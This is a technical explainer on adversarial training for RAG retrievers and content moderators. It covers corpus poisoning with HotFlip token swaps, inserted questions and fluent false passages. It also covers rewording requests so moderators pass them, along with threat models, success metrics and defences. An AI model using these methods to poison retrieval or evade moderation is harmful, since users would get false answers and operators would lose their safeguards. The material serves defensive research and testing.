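# Adversarial training of retrievers and content moderators in retrieval-augmented generation

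## How retrieval pipelines use retrievers and moderators, and what adversarial training does

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever picks relevant passages from a document collection, the system adds them to the prompt, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Many RAG systems also run a content moderator (or guard or safeguard model), a separate model that labels prompts, passages or answers as allowed or disallowed. Both components make mistakes that people can exploit by writing text for that purpose. A seller or propagandist may add or edit passages so that chosen queries retrieve them, which is known as corpus poisoning. Someone with a forbidden request may reword it until the moderator allows it.

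Adversarial training is one of the main countermeasures. Developers build inputs that make a model fail, attach the correct label or ranking, and train the model on them. The method took its standard form in image classification, where it can be stated cleanly in mathematical terms. It fits search and moderation less neatly. The main open question is whether a model trained to resist one kind of attack also resists kinds that were not in its training.

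### One query through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a household assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If the assistant has a moderator that screens prompts, the moderator reads the question first. According to *GSPR* (2025), a paper on moderators that reason from written policies, a system usually refuses a flagged prompt automatically, but discards a flagged answer and has the language model generate another. This question is harmless, so blocking it would be a false refusal.

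The question then goes to a dense retriever, a model that turns queries and passages into vectors (lists of several hundred numbers) and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. The stored passage vectors form the index. They are computed before the question arrives, which makes the search fast, but the retriever never processes the question and a passage together. A reranker processes both together and gives a more precise relevance score, but it has to run once per passage, so it can only handle a shortlist. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, search 8.8 million passages with the retriever and pass the top 100 to the reranker, which cannot recover a passage outside that 100.

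The system puts the best few passages into the prompt, and the language model writes its answer. A moderator may then check the answer before the user sees it. Often the same model checks both the user's query and the answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a moderator that labels either the user's latest query or the assistant's reply, depending on its instructions.

Retrieved text can change a moderator's verdict even when the text is harmless. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five moderators 6,795 harmful queries, once alone and once with five benign Wikipedia passages attached. Three of the moderators were versions of Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned for moderation, and two were general-purpose models prompted to do the same job. The passages didn't make the requests any less harmful, but adding them changed the verdict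 in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes overturned a correct decision. When moderators judged answers instead of queries, 8.4% of verdicts changed. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect. The experiment involved no attacker, so a moderator trained only on bare prompts can be unreliable in a retrieval pipeline even when nobody is trying to fool it.

### Similarity scores, contrastive training and thresholds

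The usual measure of closeness between vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For a query $q$, a passage $p$ and an encoder $E$ that produces the vectors,

$$s(q,p)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(p)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(p)\rVert}.$$

Vectors that point the same way score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. An untrained encoder gives no useful scores, so developers fit it by contrastive training: each example holds a query, a relevant passage $p^+$ and some irrelevant passages, and the training pushes the relevant one to outscore the rest. The common loss, as Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) write it in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, is

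$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\,s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{p\in C}e^{\,s(q,p)/\tau}},$$

where $C$ contains the relevant passage and the irrelevant ones, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in score count. Tamber and colleagues use a temperature of 0.01. Say the passage on bleach and ammonia scores 0.82 and an advertisement for a cleaning spray scores 0.80. Dividing by 0.01 turns that gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2, the relevant passage takes about 88% of the total weight, and the loss is a modest 0.13.

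The choice of irrelevant passages, called negatives, largely determines what the encoder learns. For a query about bleach, it learns little from negatives about football. Wischounig and colleagues compare results on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, using a measure (MRR@10) that rewards placing a relevant passage near the top of the first ten. Negatives borrowed from other queries in the same training batch give 0.261. Harder negatives, selected once by keyword matching, give 0.299. A method called ANCE, which keeps using recent versions of the retriever to find passages it currently mistakes for relevant ones, reaches 0.330. However, the survey cites an estimate that 70% of the highly ranked passages without a relevance label are relevant, and training on those as negatives penalises the encoder for ranking relevant passages highly.

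A moderator needs a cut-off as well as a score. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, treat moderation at Meta as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a given policy. The system flags the content when

$$P_\theta(\text{violation}\mid\text{policy},\text{content})\ge t,$$

and the developers set the threshold $t$ on held-out data, according to how many missed violations and false alarms they can accept. In practice people often keep a default. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes one setup that puts ten questions about each social media post to a moderator, one per category of harm, and treats the post as safe if every score is below 0.5.

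An attack on a moderator therefore only has to bring the score below the threshold $t$. Lowering $t$ would catch more attacks, but it would also block more questions about bleach. If a moderator scores harmless questions high, its operators have to raise $t$, which lets more attacks through. Harmless training examples therefore affect security too. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which trains moderators on synthetic data generated from written rules, adding data from a list of harmless topics improved robustness by over 40%. The paper attributes this to the extra data helping the model identify harmless queries, which its developers use to set the thresholds.

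### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on examples as they come. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea the form that later work still uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

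Here $x$ is an input drawn from the data $D$, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $\delta$ a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes the attacker may make. The goal is to find the parameters that give the lowest average loss when the attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to every input.

The inner maximization is the attack, which keeps the model's parameters fixed and looks for the input change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is training, which updates the parameters to lower the loss on the changed input, using its correct label. Each update changes the model's weak points, so the two steps alternate.

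The inner step is fairly tractable for images. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker shift every pixel by an amount too small to change what a person sees, so the correct label stays the same. Pixel values are continuous, and the gradient of the loss shows which way to move each one. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, then moves back to the nearest permitted image if the step went too far. They started it from 100,000 random points around individual images and consistently reached similar losses, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks still correctly classified over 89% of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), but only 46% of small colour photographs (CIFAR10).

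The formula also implies that if the loss is small for *every* change in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack can succeed. This guarantee has two limitations, both of which are worse for text. It doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and it depends on the true maximum loss, while a real attack algorithm finds only the highest loss among the changes it tries.

### What changes for retrievers and moderators

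A classifier's error is a wrong label on one input. A retriever's error is a wrong ordering, and it depends on everything else in the corpus. For an attacker who rewrites an irrelevant passage $p^-$, the objective becomes roughly

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,p^+,p^-)}\Big[\max_{p'\in A(p^-)}L(\theta;\,q,\,p^+,\,p')\Big],$$

where $A(p^-)$ contains the permitted rewrites that leave the passage irrelevant to the query. If a rewrite lifts the cleaning-spray advertisement from 0.80 to 0.84, it overtakes the safety passage at 0.82, whose share of the weight drops from 88% to 12%, and the loss jumps from 0.13 to about 2.13. Training then pushes the advertisement back down. But it does so within a small group (Tamber and colleagues train on one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones per query), whereas the deployed retriever has to get the order right among millions.

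There is some disagreement about whether the training target can be specified. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), a study of attacks on search across images and text, argues that it is hard to say which inputs should end up close together during robust training, and that the method may not scale to realistic models. Tamber and colleagues avoid much of the first problem because they don't need a correct position for every vector. They only require that an irrelevant text not outscore a relevant one, which is easy to check. This rule depends on correct relevance labels, and the 70% estimate above casts some doubt on those. It also does not protect against passages that are on topic but false. A page claiming that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix is still relevant to the user's question by any ordinary standard.

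Text is also discrete. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the inner step becomes a search through possible edits. In a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about three million ways to replace one token and several trillion ways to replace two. Gradients can suggest promising replacements, but the search still has to test them. Another option is to perturb the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. This makes the problem continuous again, but the model then trains on inputs that may not correspond to any actual text.

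A moderator is an ordinary classifier, so the original objective applies to it almost unchanged. The difficulty lies in $y$ and $\mathcal{S}$. The correct label depends on a written policy, and policies differ between operators and change over time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two models that label content under whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which infer the boundary indirectly from many labelled examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) instead builds the policy into training. It fixes the policy before generating any data and specifies both the behaviour to block and the neighbouring uses to protect, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. With either approach, the quality of an attack example depends on the policy used to label it, and some stored attacks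 may have the wrong label after the policy changes.

People who attack moderators don't limit themselves to small edits, so a realistic $\mathcal{S}$ has to include more than those. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) gives an example of a more realistic inner step. Human contributors saw a violent snippet of fiction and a classifier's score for it, and had to rewrite the snippet, in any way they liked, until the score fell below 5% while the text stayed clearly violent. No distance measure defines that set of rewrites, and a person has to judge whether the label still applies.

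### Fixed augmentation, repeated rounds and online training

Projects cannot compute the inner maximum exactly, so they approximate it, and they differ in how often they attack the model again as it changes. The literature tends to call all of these approaches adversarial training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, uses the term for training on newly found or synthesised inputs in general, from simple data augmentation to deliberate adversarial search.

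Fixed augmentation generates the attacks once. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a typical case, in which a tool called MTTM rewrote toxic messages so that moderation software missed them. The study labelled the rewrites as toxic, added them to a classifier's training data and retrained the classifier. For one type of rewrite, visual-based substitution, the rate at which the tool found errors fell from 71.3% to 0.0%, while accuracy on the original test set fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. The drop to zero is limited evidence of robustness, because the same tool supplied the attacks for both training and testing. An adaptive attacker would search for new rewrites that the retrained classifier misses.

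Adversarial training can be repeated in rounds, with new attacks against the updated model each time. In each round of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) optimise 200 attacked examples against the current model and add them to a growing pool. They then train the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. The attacks become slightly outdated as the model changes within a round. The pool also retains old attacks, which may help the model remember what it learned in earlier rounds.

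Online adversarial training generates new attacks throughout training, usually for every batch. Tamber and colleagues do this for several of their methods, editing each passage in the batch. New attacks are not necessarily strong, however. To save compute, Tamber and colleagues make only one edit step per passage in training, while the search they use for testing runs for up to 512 steps. A project that spends an hour generating each attack and reuses it for a week may train against stronger attacks than one that attacks every batch with a single swap.

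The selection of hard negatives in ordinary retriever training developed similarly. Keyword-selected negatives stay fixed, like a one-off set of attacks, while ANCE periodically searches for new negatives with a recent version of the model, which resembles repeated rounds of attacks. The rise from 0.299 to 0.330 is some reason to expect that keeping up with the model helps, but it measures ranking on unattacked text, and the negatives are passages already in the corpus, which nobody wrote to deceive the retriever. Frequent renewal also doesn't guarantee variety, since a retriever that gets new token swaps in every batch still trains only on token swaps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* questions whether adversarial search ever "bottoms out" in a robust model, since it may only fix the kind of failure that is easiest to find.

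## Deciding which attackers to defend against and what counts as failure

Which attacks are worth training against depends on where the retriever and moderator will run and who can reach them, so developers need to establish both before generating any attacks. They usually record this in a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a retrieval pipeline, it should cover who can write to the corpus, who controls the prompt, what the attacker knows about the models and how many attempts they get. It also has to define a successful attack separately for the retriever and the moderator, because one definition won't cover both.

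### Access, knowledge and attempts

Most studies of corpus poisoning assume that the attacker can only add documents. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* (2026) can append one document for each question they target, but can't edit or delete existing ones. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats insert-only access as realistic and also assumes that the attacker can't read the corpus. These assumptions suit a help desk that indexes customers' messages, but they are too optimistic for a shared wiki, where anyone with an account can read and rewrite pages. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), vector search libraries such as FAISS don't track who owns a document or who may write to it, so the surrounding system has to control access. Access control doesn't stop an attacker who has a legitimate account.

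The person typing the query is usually the victim in corpus poisoning, but usually the attacker in an attack on a moderator. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) covers a mixed case, in which a compromised plugin or proxy server adds a short suffix to the user's query, and the suffix steers retrieval towards passages that the attacker planted earlier. The attacker doesn't need to know the question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume that the attacker can't alter queries, and class such changes as jailbreaking. Both assumptions about access to queries are reasonable, but results obtained under one don't carry over to the other.

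White-box access means the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients from them. Black-box access means the attacker doesn't have the parameters, but studies differ on what the attacker has instead. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, the attacker can query the retriever and see what it returns. Zhang and colleagues rule this out. The attacker in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) sees only the system's finished answers, while the attacker in *InceptionRAG* (2026) can use the language model through its public interface. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* writes documents without any output from the target system, but with help from their own language model. Two retrievers that both withstand "black-box attacks" may therefore have been tested against attackers with very different access. A threat model is more useful if it lists the outputs the attacker can see.

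The attacker's knowledge of the queries also matters. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates attacks on a known question from attacks on a distribution of questions, where the attacker optimises against a sample, hoping the attack will also work on similar questions. A seller of cleaning spray, for example, can guess that people will search for "best kitchen cleaner". By contrast, the attacker in *MIRAGE* (2025) knows neither the wording nor the topic of future queries and can insert only one document.

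The number of attempts can turn a small weakness into a serious one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p=1\%$, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who learn from their failures will do better. Against a moderator, an attacker's budget is the number of prompts they can send before the operator blocks their account. Against a retriever, it is mainly the number of passages they can plant. If the system gives the language model five passages, three planted ones form a majority, and *TriShieldRAG* identifies this as the case where its later layers of defence can fail.

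### Families of attack

**Token edits** change individual tokens, usually by following the retriever's gradients, until the passage's vector is close to those of the target queries. The result is often gibberish. The examples in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) mix fragments of words from several languages and scripts. A person would spot them at once, and a filter for unnatural text may too.

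With **inserted text**, the attacker adds readable text to a passage, such as the target question or an instruction to the language model. The attacker might add "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" to the start of the cleaning-spray advertisement and leave the rest unchanged. This requires no technical skill or access to the retriever.

**Fluent false passages** are well written, on topic and wrong, like a page claiming that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix. They contain no odd tokens or stray questions that a retriever could learn to penalize.

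Actual attacks often combine these. PoisonedRAG, a common baseline, puts the target question and an argument for a false answer in the same document (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026, *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*). A retriever that learns to discount the inserted question may still rank the document highly because of the rest of its text.

Attacks on moderators are harder to categorize. People reword a forbidden request, disguise its key terms, surround it with harmless material or spread it over several messages. If the moderator reads retrieved passages, someone who can write to the corpus may also be able to influence the moderator. She et al. found that even benign passages changed about one verdict in ten, so passages written to change verdicts could plausibly change more.

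### How easily planted passages reach the top

Research on poisoning dense retrievers largely starts with Zhong, Huang and colleagues' *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023). They grouped training queries by similarity and used token edits to build one 50-token passage for each group. They then added these passages to the corpus and tested queries they had not used to optimise the passages. They counted an attack on a query as successful if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results.

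A single planted passage fooled Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled data, on 84% of test queries from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search questions. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages were harder to fool. With 50 planted passages, the attack's success rate against them ranged from 19% to 81%. With 500, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the success rate was at least 50% against every dense retriever in that comparison.

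The attack carried over to new queries and corpora much better than to new models, so the attacker needed the right model but not the exact queries. Passages built for Contriever using Natural Questions reached the top 20 results for 94% of questions about finance. But passages built for one retriever worked against closely related models on fewer than 0.5% of queries and against unrelated models on none. They also had no effect on BM25, a standard keyword-matching method.

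Newer retrievers, built on large language models, are mostly harder to poison in this way. Li and colleagues ran a similar white-box attack on eight open retrievers, again with 50-token passages, unseen test queries and a top-20 criterion. The table gives success rates for five of them with 50 planted passages. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
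|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever and BGE-M3 are older designs, and the other three use large language models. Linq's results depend heavily on the choice of test questions, since it looks almost immune on MS MARCO but fails on nearly half of HotpotQA. GTE's zeros are harder to interpret because its developers haven't published its training details, so outsiders can't tell where the resistance comes from. The zeros also mean only that this search found no effective passage, and a longer passage or a better search might succeed.

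Li and colleagues then took the passages built for each retriever and planted them in the corpora of all the others. The success rate stayed below 1% for every pairing. This is reassuring about attackers who don't know which retriever they face, but other attackers are worth considering too. All eight models are public, so anyone who learns which one a company uses can download it and run the white-box attack. An attacker could also train an imitation of the target and attack that. The study did not test this, partly because good imitations of large retrievers are expensive to train.

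Contriever is vulnerable partly because it scores passages by dot product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the vectors' lengths. An attacker can raise either score by turning the passage's vector towards the query's, but under the dot product, once the two point in roughly similar directions, making the passage's vector longer also raises the score. Zhang and colleagues tested Contriever with both rules on Natural Questions. Phantom, a white-box attack that targets any query containing a chosen trigger word, went from 0% success with cosine similarity to 97% with the dot product. BadRAG, which also uses triggers, went from 35% to 81%. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG hardly changed (61% and 63%), presumably because the vector of a passage that contains the question already points in nearly the same direction as the query's. Switching to cosine similarity may therefore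 be an easy defence against some attackers but do little against others.

### From retrieval to a wrong answer

A high-ranking passage does damage only if the language model relies on it. Zhang and colleagues measured this step for 13 poisoning attacks, using 100 target queries for each category of attack. By default, Contriever fetched five passages, and GPT-4o-mini wrote an answer and then judged whether it was the one the attacker wanted. On Natural Questions, the attacks that pushed a specific false answer succeeded 51% to 97% of the time.

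White-box access to the retriever raised PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 64%, and that of a prompt-injection attack from 94% to 97%. The success of token edits, by contrast, depended almost entirely on access to the right model. An attacker who knows the question can succeed with readable text alone, so a developer who prepares only for gradient-based attacks, which take more skill, would remain exposed to less skilled attackers.

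The same attacks did much worse when the researchers added more correct passages to the corpus. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium addition and to 3% with a large one. The most resilient attack, CorruptRAG-AK, fell from 88% to 50% and then 20%. In the original corpus, most queries retrieved only one correct passage, which left four places for planted text. A retriever with the same parameters may therefore be safe on well-covered subjects and vulnerable on obscure ones.

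Chunking and reranking also weaken many attacks. Most deployed systems split documents into short chunks before indexing them, and many rerank the results. Nie and colleagues tested three existing attacks, including PoisonedRAG, with six language models and three question sets. The attacks succeeded in 84% to 96% of cases with a retriever alone, and in 12% to 37% after the researchers added chunking and reranking. Chunking can separate the text that gets a document retrieved from the text that contains the false answer, and rerankers give higher scores to chunks that answer the question on their own.

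To measure the effect of chunking, Nie and colleagues divided the similarity score of a document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. PoisonedRAG's median ratio was 0.32 with chunks of 128 characters, or roughly twenty words, and almost 0.4 higher with chunks of 512 characters. A developer who moves to longer chunks may therefore lose much of the protection from chunking by accident.

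The protection from chunking and reranking also depends on the attacker not expecting them. Nie and colleagues built an attack that writes self-contained passages and optimises them for both the retriever and the reranker. Its success rate stayed above 88% in their main test of the full pipeline, though it fell as low as 70% with 128-character chunks and a method that computes vectors for the whole document before splitting it. This attacker knows more than PoisonedRAG's, since they have models of the same type as the target's. The preprint's text and tables are also inconsistent about which part of the attack matters most. Even so, the main comparison is good reason not to rely on chunking and reranking as a defence.

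Absolute success rates are hard to compare across studies. Nie and colleagues measured an 88% success rate for black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with GPT-4o and no defences, while Zhang and colleagues measured 54% under the same conditions.

### A separate definition of failure for each component

One of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe makes a system answer "Tim Cook" when a user asks who runs OpenAI. A harm moderator has no reason to block the planted passage, which contains no threats, abuse or dangerous instructions and breaks no ordinary content policy. The moderator can label every text correctly while the user gets a false answer. Other attacks make the system reply "I don't know" to questions it could answer, and that reply is even less likely to break a policy. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* extends this to "soft failures", in which the system doesn't openly refuse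 but still fails to help the user. None of the seven defences in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is a harm moderator, so its results can't show how much one would help.

A ranking failure is easy to check by machine. The tester knows which passages are planted, so a program can look for them in the results. For a set of queries $Q$ and planted passages $A$, the success rate that Zhong and colleagues use is

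$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[A\cap \mathrm{Top}_k(q)\neq\varnothing\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_k(q)$ is the set of $k$ passages the retriever returns and the bracket counts 1 if any of them is planted. Nobody has to read the passages, but somebody does have to choose $k$. A planted passage in 15th place counts as a success when $k=20$, yet never reaches a language model that receives only the top five.

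A ranking failure doesn't always lead to a false answer. With the medium-sized addition to Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG had a slightly higher retrieval score than CorruptRAG-AK (0.48 against 0.40) but produced the attacker's answer 11% of the time, against 50%. *MIRAGE* therefore scores retrieval and generation separately and requires an attack to succeed at both. Checking the answer also takes some interpretation. *PIDP-Attack* counts a success when the attacker's exact string appears in the reply. This test is easy to run and repeatable, but if the string is "Tim Cook", it would also count "Tim Cook does not run OpenAI". A language model used as a judge can avoid that mistake but can make others.

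Deciding whether a moderator has failed requires judgement. If someone rewrites a forbidden request and the moderator allows it, the attack may have succeeded, or the rewriting may have removed what made the request harmful. In the second case the moderator was right, and training it to block the text would teach it to refuse harmless prompts. The threat model should therefore specify the applicable policy version, who or what judges harm, and what happens when judges disagree.

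Defences can also fail by removing good material. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, TrustRAG, which combines a filter for suspicious passages with other safeguards, cut PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%, with a false positive rate of 3%. With the medium-sized addition of correct passages, the false positive rate rose to 94%. With the large addition, PoisonedRAG succeeded 3% of the time with or without TrustRAG, but turning TrustRAG on lowered the share of correct answers from 89% to 73%. Developers who counted only successful attacks as failures would have missed this.

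### Example: a company search assistant

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers employees' questions from its wiki, official policies and customer support tickets. Its threat model might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Writing to the corpus | Customers can add tickets but can't read or edit the index. Employees can read and edit the wiki. Only the HR and finance teams can edit official policies. |
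| Control of the prompt | Signed-in employees write the prompts. The security team deals separately with software that might alter them on the way. |
| Knowledge of the models | The retriever and reranker are public models, so attackers may have the weights. Employees can see whether the moderator blocks a prompt, but not its score. |
| Knowledge of the queries | Attackers can guess common questions word for word. |
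| Attempts | An attacker can plant up to 50 passages. An employee can send 100 flagged prompts before someone reviews the account. |
| Attacks on retrieval | Token edits and inserted text in tickets; fluent false passages in tickets and on the wiki. |
| Retriever failure | A planted passage enters the top 100, which go to the reranker. |
| Reranker failure | A planted passage enters the top five, which go to the language model. |
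| Moderator failure | The moderator allows text that two reviewers consider a breach of the written policy, or blocks text that they consider harmless. |
| Answer failure | The answer contradicts an official policy, or the assistant refuses a question that the corpus answers. |

Suppose an employee changes the hotel allowance on a wiki page from £150 to £500. The page is still relevant to "how much can I spend on a hotel?", so the retriever is likely to return it, and the moderator is unlikely to block a hotel price. Training either model on token edits would make no difference. The corpus probably holds only one or two other pages on the subject, so there is little correct text to outweigh the false figure. The company would do better to require approval for edits to such pages, or to have the assistant give the finance team's policy priority over the wiki. Adversarial training is better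 suited to a customer's ticket that repeats the hotel question and then advertises a hotel, because the ticket doesn't answer the question and the correct ranking is clear.

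## Generating attack examples for training

Adversarial training needs attack examples in bulk. MS MARCO alone has 532,761 training pairs of queries and relevant passages, so developers have to trade the strength of each example against its cost. They can edit passages at random, choose token swaps by gradient, shift the vectors that represent tokens, insert text, or have a language model rewrite whole passages. (Moderators need attack prompts instead, which developers often generate with a language model.)

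### Random edits

Damaging the text at random takes the least computation of any method, almost none, and requires no access to the retriever. Tamber and colleagues insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words, making one such edit per training example.

An attacker can raise a passage's score much more by making many random edits and keeping the ones that increase it. Tamber and colleagues started with a passage about trees and the query "is caffeine an narcotic", and edited only the second half of the passage. After 407 random edits, the passage ranked first for the query, although its second half was garbled.

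A single random edit will usually miss a model's weak points. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a character-level classifier that sorts news stories by topic. The paper's strongest attack fooled the classifier 98.2% of the time without adversarial training. Training on random character changes lowered this only to 95.6%, while training on changes chosen by gradient lowered it to 69.3%. This was a small, older classifier with four labels, so the gap could be quite different for a retriever.

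### HotFlip: choosing token swaps by gradient

HotFlip, the method that Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. Inside the model, each token has a vector, called its embedding. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_{\text{new}}$ that of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the similarity score $s$ with respect to $e_{\text{old}}$. For a small change, the score behaves almost like a straight line:

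$$s(e_{\text{new}})\approx s(e_{\text{old}})+g\cdot(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}).$$

Subtracting the old score gives the HotFlip estimate:

$$\Delta s\approx g\cdot(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose an attacker wants the cleaning-spray advertisement to rank higher for the question about dangerous mixtures, and considers replacing the word "fresh". For simplicity, this example uses two-dimensional embeddings, though real ones have hundreds of dimensions. The gradient is $(0.4,-0.2)$ and the embedding of "fresh" is $(0.1,0.3)$. The candidate replacements are "bleach" at $(0.6,0.1)$ and "ammonia" at $(0.2,-0.5)$.

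$$\text{bleach: } 0.4(0.6-0.1)-0.2(0.1-0.3)=0.20+0.04=0.24$$

$$\text{ammonia: } 0.4(0.2-0.1)-0.2(-0.5-0.3)=0.04+0.16=0.20$$

HotFlip would rank "bleach" first. The embedding of "fresh" affects both estimates equally, so ranking replacements at one position only requires computing $g\cdot e_{\text{new}}$. Zhong and colleagues use this shorter formula in their attack on retrievers. One forward and one backward pass through the model provide the gradient, and one matrix multiplication then ranks the whole vocabulary. Without the estimate, the retriever would have to score every possible swap separately.

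The estimate is only reliable for small changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change. Suppose the score curves downwards along the first dimension, with a second derivative of $-0.8$. The correction is half of that times the square of the step. "Bleach" moves 0.5 along this dimension, so the correction lowers its estimated gain by 0.10, to 0.14. "Ammonia" moves only 0.1, so its gain falls by 0.004 and is still about 0.20. "Ammonia" is therefore the better choice, despite its lower initial estimate.

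Errors like this are common. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with their true effects. The gradient's first choice was the best swap only 9% of the time, and the best swap was among its top ten 58% of the time. The attack therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then rescores the shortlist with the retriever. At each step, Zhong and colleagues pick a random position, take the 100 tokens with the highest estimates, use the retriever to score the passage with each one, and choose the best. Over 5,000 steps, they may score as many as 500,000 versions of one passage.

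Much of HotFlip's success comes from rescoring the shortlisted tokens. When Su and colleagues filled the shortlist with random tokens, a single planted passage still reached Contriever's top 20 for 80% of test questions from Natural Questions, compared with 91% for HotFlip. The gradient mattered more against ANCE, where random tokens succeeded for 31% of questions and HotFlip for 66%. They also proposed a search that shortlists a few tokens at every position instead of many at a random one. It raised success against ANCE to 81% but made little difference against DPR, another common retriever.

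### What HotFlip costs and misses

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) needed about four hours on one GPU to generate a single 50-token passage with Zhong and colleagues' code. Most of that time went on computing gradients for each query separately. They cut the total to 15 minutes, mainly by averaging the query vectors and computing one gradient for the average. With dot-product scores, the mean score over a batch of queries equals the score against their mean vector, so this doesn't change what the search optimizes. The faster version matched the original with 50 planted passages, but with only one, its results against Contriever varied widely between runs.

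Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small language model, could separate HotFlip's gibberish passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly by how improbable they were. A system that already filters out improbable text may therefore gain little from training on them. But these passages can also include a readable message. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed conspiracy claim and optimised only the rest, ten such passages still reached the top 20 for 60% of test queries against Contriever.

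HotFlip passages also rarely work on retrievers other than the one they were made for, so developers who reuse another model's examples may be training against attacks that don't threaten their own. The attacks also depend on the scoring rule. Against Contriever, which uses the dot product, the search produced vectors with an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages in the same corpus. Longer vectors don't raise cosine similarity, so a developer whose system uses cosine similarity should generate attacks with it.

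Developers who rent a retriever through an API can't compute its gradients. They could train an imitation and attack that instead, but Li and colleagues (2026), who studied retrievers built on large language models, warn that a poor imitation can make the real retriever look much harder to attack than it is.

A masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context, can also suggest the swaps. This method requires the retriever's scores but not its parameters, and the text stays much more readable. In the trees example, HotFlip needed 40 swaps to reach first place and the masked language model needed 113. However, the language model's edits introduced text about coffee cravings, which made the passage's "irrelevant" label less reliable. Tamber and colleagues use these swaps only for testing.

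### Perturbing token embeddings

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used on images, avoids the search through the vocabulary. It shifts the token embeddings directly, within a ball of radius $\epsilon$. Tamber and colleagues start from a random shift $\delta_0$ inside the ball and take one step that raises the training loss $L$. In its usual form, the step is

$$\delta_1=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta_0+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\lVert\nabla_\delta L\rVert}\right),$$

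where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the result back to the edge of the ball if it has gone outside. The retriever then trains on the shifted embeddings as well as the originals.

In the two-dimensional example, raising the advertisement's score also raises the loss, so the two gradients point the same way. A full step from "fresh" at $(0.1,0.3)$ with $\epsilon=0.1$ leads to about $(0.19,0.26)$. No word has that embedding, so an attacker who can only submit text cannot submit this point. The nearest word is still "fresh", at a distance of 0.1, while "bleach" is 0.44 away.

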